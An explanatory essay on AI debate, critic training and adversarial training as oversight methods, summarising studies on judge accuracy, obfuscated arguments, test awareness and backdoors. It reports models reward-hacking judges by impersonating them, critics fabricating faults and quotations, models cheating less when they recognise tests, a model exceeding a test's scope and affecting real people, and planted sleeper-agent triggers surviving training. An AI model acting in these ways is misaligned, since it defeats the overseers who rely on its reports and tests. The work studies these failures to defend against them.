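PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns. The proof uses a standard result that any such problem can be written as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions with a fast check at the end. Alice chooses the "there is" terms to make the check succeed, and Bob chooses the "for every" terms to make it fail. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

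The theorem, which Irving and colleagues call an analogy, assumes a judge that never errs and perfect play by agents with unlimited computing power. In their only experiment, the judge was a handwritten-digit classifier that saw only the pixels the debaters chose to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

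Most later experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from one expert. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) assigned this expert the wrong answer half the time, as a deliberately harsh model of training on human feedback.

In the early tests, judges answered questions about a long story. Short debates did not help them, but debate did help in the 2023 experiment. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the 2023 researchers attributed the different result to holding longer debates, letting judges ask questions, and not letting them read the story at all.

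When the story is hidden from the judge, a debater can win by quoting the relevant passage, so debate may look better in these experiments than it is elsewhere. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. They tested debate without hidden information on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic from the same model could agree or disagree with it. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for something it judged false.

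The last column gives the gain in macro-F1 from using debate instead of consultancy. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
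| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain was 7.3. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In the notation above, *a* rose and *b* hardly changed.

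Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims instead of just summarising them. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once it had seen a critique. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique supplied nearly all the benefit.

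Most of the evidence suggests that stronger debaters help judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found some evidence that judges became more accurate as debaters became more capable. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), each debater wrote several arguments and a preference model chose the best one. The debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both rose most when the judge's own model made the choice, so selecting for what persuaded the judge also made it more accurate in that setting.

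Debate helped human judges in the largest recent experiment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Reading a debate raised the share of people who chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

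That does correct mistaken beliefs, but guessing between two statements would be right 50% of the time. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that change was not statistically significant. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

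### Training with a critic

A more accurate judge is useful for training only if it stays accurate while the learner is being trained to score well with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. They used the true answers to measure accuracy but not to compute the reward.

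In the baseline, a solver called Alice wrote a solution and the judge voted on it eight times. Her reward *r* was the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, a critic called Bob critiqued her solution before the vote and earned 1 − *r*. One network played both Alice and Bob.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She inserted comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training about nine in ten of her solutions contained them. The judge's written analysis shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

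With Bob, the judge stayed close to its initial reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers can't tell when to stop training. The comparison is based on four debate runs and three baseline runs, and debate took more steps to reach its peak.

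It is less clear whether the critic needs to keep improving. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 by selecting from many samples instead of training. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal proof, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. Choosing the solutions the judge rated highest sometimes lowered accuracy, and adding a critic mostly prevented this. But choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference.

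Kenton and colleagues report the opposite from preliminary runs, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible. Over a long training run, a solver can learn a trick that works on every problem against a fixed opponent, such as a frozen critic. Arcadia's solver cannot learn such a trick because the method treats each problem separately. Arcadia also suggests that its problems may have been too easy, or its selection too weak, for a better critic to matter.

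### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range held the lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when he doesn't know where the lie is. Let *x* be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find its factors. Alice claims that *x* is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor.

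Both debaters know one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. If Bob has to choose a range to challenge, he has a one in ten chance of picking the false one. If Alice then divides that range into ten, and then divides one of those into ten, his chance of following the lie through all three levels is one in a thousand. This is an obfuscated argument, and it lets a liar beat an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong. In 2020, researchers running debates between people saw such arguments arise unplanned.

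One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in a form a person could check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) prove that an honest debater can then win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with exponentially more. But this gives up much of the brevity that made debate attractive.

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short format and changes what each side does:

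1. Alice, the prover, gives her answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim is true. Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability that Bob's estimate assigns to her answer.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and may bet that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they repeat the process until a person can judge what is left.

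If Alice bets that a probability *p* is too low, she earns 1 − *p* when the subclaim is true and loses *p* when it is false. Betting that it is too high reverses the sign of each payoff. Until the last round, Bob's estimates for the next level are used in place of the truth.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose Alice bets that this is too low for one range. Nine times in ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she earns 0. Betting that it is too high also earns 0. She gets almost nothing from step 1 either, since Bob has run the quick test and puts the probability that *x* is prime near 0. Bob only needs probabilities that Alice can't improve on, so he no longer has to find the lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can produce these probabilities with not too much more computation than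 Alice uses.

The drawback is that Bob can defeat an honest prover's fragile argument by casting a little doubt on each part. The guarantee for Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose that two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. Overturning the majority would require reversing a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10.

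An honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, where *d* is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Bob's errors have to be small next to this payoff, and the computation he needs grows with the inverse square of the error he allows. For the same number of subclaims, the less stable argument would therefore cost him about 1,500 times as much. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim along with the false ones. (The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which a revision in 2026 corrects with a new definition of stability.)

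Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play this game on questions about long passages. Neither side learned. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the prover often split claims into barely related subclaims. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, but their models were small and their debates were shallow. The result shows that the game is hard to learn from scratch. Because they did not test obfuscated arguments, it gives little evidence about whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

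### Critics whose claims a program checks

A critic is less able to win by persuasion if something other than the judge's opinion decides whether it is right. *RLAC* (2025) trains a language model to write biographies or programs, and a critic to name one criterion that each answer probably fails, such as a fact that may be wrong in a biography or a test case for a program. An outside validator then checks whether the answer fails that criterion. If it does, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed.

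The method comes from treating an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion *c*. Its reward is then its worst score:

reward = min over *c* of *R*(answer, *c*)

where *R* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Checking every criterion is expensive, and for a program it is impossible. The critic searches for the worst one, like the adversary that searches for the most damaging change to a picture.

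The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. FactScore is the share of stated facts that are correct.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Facts checked in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model (ArmoRM) | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

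The critic removed about two-thirds of the errors that remained with the fixed reward model. Its advantage over checking every fact was mainly that it needed fewer checks. In programming, RLAC raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score on a set of benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6 with 192,000 test cases, while running a fixed set of tests raised it to 55.9 with 7.86 million.

Two further experiments, on the smaller Qwen3-4B, showed that a reliable validator was essential and that training the critic was useful. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. When they froze the critic, FactScore reached 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 with a trained critic, but the model had learned to say less. It stated 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before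 training. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while a trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

### Training the judge on answers that fool it

Developers can also use an adversary to improve the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. Known answers determined which solutions were correct, so each incorrect solution that fooled the verifier was also an example it could learn from.

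As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's work, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The second result shows that training against a small verifier can produce errors that also mislead people.

Making solutions easy to check also made them less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by leaving the solver fixed and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions to be easier to verify. It reports that legibility can improve without loss of accuracy, but leaves a careful test with human readers to future work.

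When there are no known answers, the judge is often a reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, which trains an adversary to find answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. The retrained reward models were harder to exploit and produced better language models than ones trained without such answers. Older attacks that swap synonyms or change a text's style usually failed to fool reward models, but the learned adversary found faults that those attacks had missed.

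A stronger adversary doesn't necessarily help more. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained reward models at medium and high adversarial strength, then used them to train two Llama models. Both kinds of reward model kept the Llama models closer to their starting point than an ordinary reward model did, and an AI judge preferred the results. The judge's preference did not differ by a statistically significant amount between medium and high strength.

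### Faults that are not there

When the critic's reward depends on the judge's opinion, it can be easier for the critic to invent faults than to find real ones. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, which drove both *a* and *b* towards 1. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training with current models. They prevented it by penalising critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words, although a short limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle error.

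Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. One prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and another to argue against Alice. Both versions ended up making the same objections because their reward was the same. Some objections were about steps Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

How much Bob could mislead the judge depended on the judge's ability. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. Bob then began bluffing with made-up quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. Allowing Alice a rebuttal restored much of the lost accuracy. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing, probably because their critics had not been trained to win and made fewer false claims.

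Rhetoric that has nothing to do with the truth can also sway people. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early anchoring claim. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the real culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. They also didn't test debates where both sides used these techniques.

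Adding judges does not reliably help. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of AI judges showed no significant gain. In panels of copies of one model, a lone correct judge abandoned the right answer more often than a lone incorrect judge adopted it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

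In the evidence so far, truth has a clear advantage when the judge can confirm a fault without trusting the critic, by running a test or looking up a fact. The advantage is weaker when the judge has to follow an argument. Kenton and colleagues tested this directly by training the critic, Bob, on frozen solutions with the true answers available. When his reward depended on classifying each solution correctly, he learned to do it reasonably well. When it depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, because the judge's verdicts were too erratic or too hard to change.

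## Faults that no adversary can bring out

A critic can expose a fault in an answer only after the learner has given that answer, so some faults may never show up during training, however good the adversary is. Two models that behave identically on every training input get the same reward, even if one of them would cause serious harm in a situation that training never included. KataGo's surviving faults were easier to deal with, because adversaries could find them with enough computation.

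### Situations that nobody can construct

Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) works out how much reassurance a clean test record gives. Assume that a model has the same unknown chance of failing on every input, that all values of this chance are equally likely beforehand, and that inputs in real use resemble those in testing. After *m* inputs without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next *n* is

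*n* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

After a million clean tests on random inputs, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 uses, 50% over the next million and 99% over the next 100 million. Such testing is therefore reassuring only if the model will see far fewer inputs in use than it did in testing.

An adversary should do better because it looks for failures instead of waiting for them. Paul Christiano suggested using adversarial training to remove unacceptable behaviour, which is a narrower category than wrong behaviour. Hubinger explains that honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. The hope is that a model can avoid unacceptable behaviour everywhere without its main task becoming much harder.

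Christiano also gave the standard example of a fault that this search can't find. RSA-2048 is a very large number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. A model could behave well unless its input contains those two primes. An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to write the input that makes it misbehave. If somebody later factors the number, the primes may appear in the model's input during real use.

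The example is contrived, but the same difficulty arises whenever a situation is easier to recognise than to create. For instance, anyone can check the prime factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but finding those factors can be beyond present methods. Other situations are hard to create because they depend on future events that nobody can predict in full detail. Some conditions may even be impossible to satisfy, and an adversary can't show that any input meets them.

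### Telling tests from real use

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of the tasks it takes to be real and on none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, its developers will measure a cheating rate of 6%. The tests it fails to recognise still provide a training signal, but the model can earn full reward on them either by no longer cheating or by getting better at recognising tests.

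Recent models appear to respond to signs that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an easy way to cheat. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%.

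This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The added line told the model that it was in a test, so the result doesn't measure how well the model recognises tests unaided. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the other tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring system was accidentally exploitable. Training may have removed cheating mainly from situations that look like traps.

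Anthropic has measured recognition more directly, with tools that read a model's internal state during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, the 43% could reflect anything from harmless caution to the concealment of a serious fault.

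The same uncertainty makes it hard to credit training when a model improves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they were aware of being tested. More generally, Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks.

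### Sleeper Agents

Even when an adversary provokes the bad behaviour, training may only make the model more selective about when it shows it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave language models a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appeared only in response to a trigger, such as a prompt indicating that the year was 2024. Adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and sometimes strengthened it by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

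Suppose a model has a single internal number that measures how closely a prompt resembles the trigger, and the model misbehaves whenever that number exceeds 0.5. The true trigger scores 1 and an ordinary prompt scores 0.1. An adversary that doesn't know the trigger finds a prompt that scores 0.6, and the developers train the model to behave well on it. This training could remove the bad behaviour, or it could just raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Either change earns full reward on the adversary's prompt, but the second leaves the true trigger working as before.

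The main objection to the experiment is that the researchers planted the fault. The experiment shows that a hidden behaviour can survive adversarial training once a model has it, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce one. A naturally learned fault might also be less durable. It could have a vaguer trigger that an adversary would hit by accident, or depend on abilities that training changes for other reasons. On the other hand, developers searching for a natural fault would not know what behaviour to look for.

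Later experiments found the same problem in other models, whose faults were also planted. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B to produce nonsense in response to eight secret keywords, then trained it further on data without the keywords. Under some settings, the further training made the responses more entrenched, even when the researchers disturbed the model at random instead of using an adversary. Entrenchment therefore doesn't require a model that is trying to protect its behaviour.

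### Describing a situation instead of creating it

One proposed answer is to give the adversary an easier job. In relaxed adversarial training, which Hubinger developed from Christiano's idea, the adversary doesn't have to produce an input that makes the model misbehave. It only has to describe one, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in the situation described. Hubinger weights this by how likely the situation is to occur, so the penalty is roughly

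max over descriptions *α* of P(*α* occurs in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given *α*)

If there is a 10% chance that the factors will appear in use, and the model would almost certainly misbehave if they did, the penalty is about 0.1. Training can reduce that penalty now, even though nobody can produce the input.

Christiano set two conditions for the descriptions. If the model would behave unacceptably under any of them, the adversary must be able to find one such description easily. It must also be fairly easy for the model to behave acceptably under all of them. "A situation that would make the model want to kill everyone" breaks the second condition, because it assumes the failure it is supposed to test for. The adversary would win against any model, like the one that walled off the goal in the maze.

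The difficulty moves to the overseer, which has to predict behaviour it can't observe. It would need tools for understanding the model's internal workings, and the model must not be able to mislead those tools. Hubinger proposes using a stronger version of the model itself as the overseer, often with people involved, but then the overseer must also be kept acceptable. The post presents this as a research agenda, and most of the conditions it lists for success are themselves unsolved problems.

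Looking inside a model might help. Christiano has argued that gradient descent can make a model competent only at things it does during training. If so, competent misbehaviour would have to rely on parts of the network that are active in training, where an overseer might find them.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Latent adversarial training puts part of this idea into practice. Its adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Write *f* for the early layers, which turn an input *x* into activations, and *g* for the remaining layers, which turn activations into an output. With *y* as the correct output, Casper and colleagues compare two objectives:

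ordinary: min over θ of Σ max over δ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x* + δ)), *y*)

latent: min over θ of Σ max over δ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*)

The first is the minimax problem from image classification, with the size of δ limited to ε. The second differs only in that the adversary adds δ to the model's activations. This has a practical advantage for language models, because an attacker can follow a gradient through the activations but can't slightly adjust text, which consists of separate pieces.

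In the one-number example, the adversary can take an ordinary prompt that scores 0.1 and raise the score directly. If ε is 0.5, the score reaches 0.6, and the fault can again survive training if the model's threshold moves to 0.7. If ε is 1, the score reaches 1.1, and any threshold high enough to withstand the attack is also too high for the true trigger. Training then removes the fault even though the adversary never found the trigger. However, a real network has thousands of activations in each layer, and an ε large enough to reach an unknown fault may also disrupt good behaviour. Some of the activations an adversary creates could never result from a real input.

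Casper and colleagues got mixed results from this method. In an image classifier with planted triggers, latent adversarial training improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and resistance to small patches by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. For triggers that were natural features of the pictures, the advantage was only 1.5%. In Llama-2-7B, training against latent attacks removed the planted keywords better with one dataset, while training against attacks on the model's input representation removed the same keywords better with another.

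Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific target. For each prompt they had a harmless answer *y* and a harmful answer *ỹ*. The adversary looks for the change in activations that makes *ỹ* most likely, and the model learns to give *y* anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses the method as a comparison for its own, writes both goals as one objective:

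min over θ, max over δ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *y*) − *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), *ỹ*)

It limits δ to a length of 6, gives the adversary 16 gradient steps for each attack and trains the model for 500 steps.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the targeted version on five language models in which other researchers had planted backdoors. A secret keyword made each model give harmful answers. The training data didn't include the keyword, only general examples of harmful and harmless text. The table gives a reward model's average score for answers to prompts containing the keyword, where higher is safer. It omits the fifth model because the comparison for that model is incomplete.

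| Keyword | Before training | DPO | DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

DPO alone, the same preference method that AdvGame uses, left four backdoors partly or almost wholly intact and embedded the fifth more strongly. Adding latent attacks greatly weakened every backdoor. Answers to prompts without the keyword scored about as well as before, and accuracy on a general knowledge test was less than one percentage point lower than with DPO alone.

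These are the most encouraging results on hidden faults, but they are too limited to support Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that the method solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers knew roughly what the bad behaviour was and had examples of it to give the adversary. Developers would have neither the knowledge nor the examples for a fault that nobody suspected. All the models tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of data, layers and ε.

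Their jailbreak tests had similar limits. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate was 14.3% after ordinary refusal training and 3.3% after training that combined latent attacks with attacks on the model's input representation. The researchers still found a way to jailbreak the model by hand.

Another of their experiments suggests that training often suppresses an ability without removing it. They trained models to lose potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, then retrained them on only two examples of the lost material, up to 20 times. This restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance when the original training had not included latent attacks, and still restored 59.9% when it had.

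### How far current tests can rule hidden faults out

For the strongest models, the published evidence comes mainly from their developers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that undiscovered severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues that the expected harm is low, which is compatible with such faults existing. Its stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent faults may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

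METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

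The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so METR did not test the models for hidden faults itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. If limited capabilities are the main reason to expect little harm from undiscovered faults, there will be less reason for that expectation as models improve, unless developers also get better at finding and removing them.
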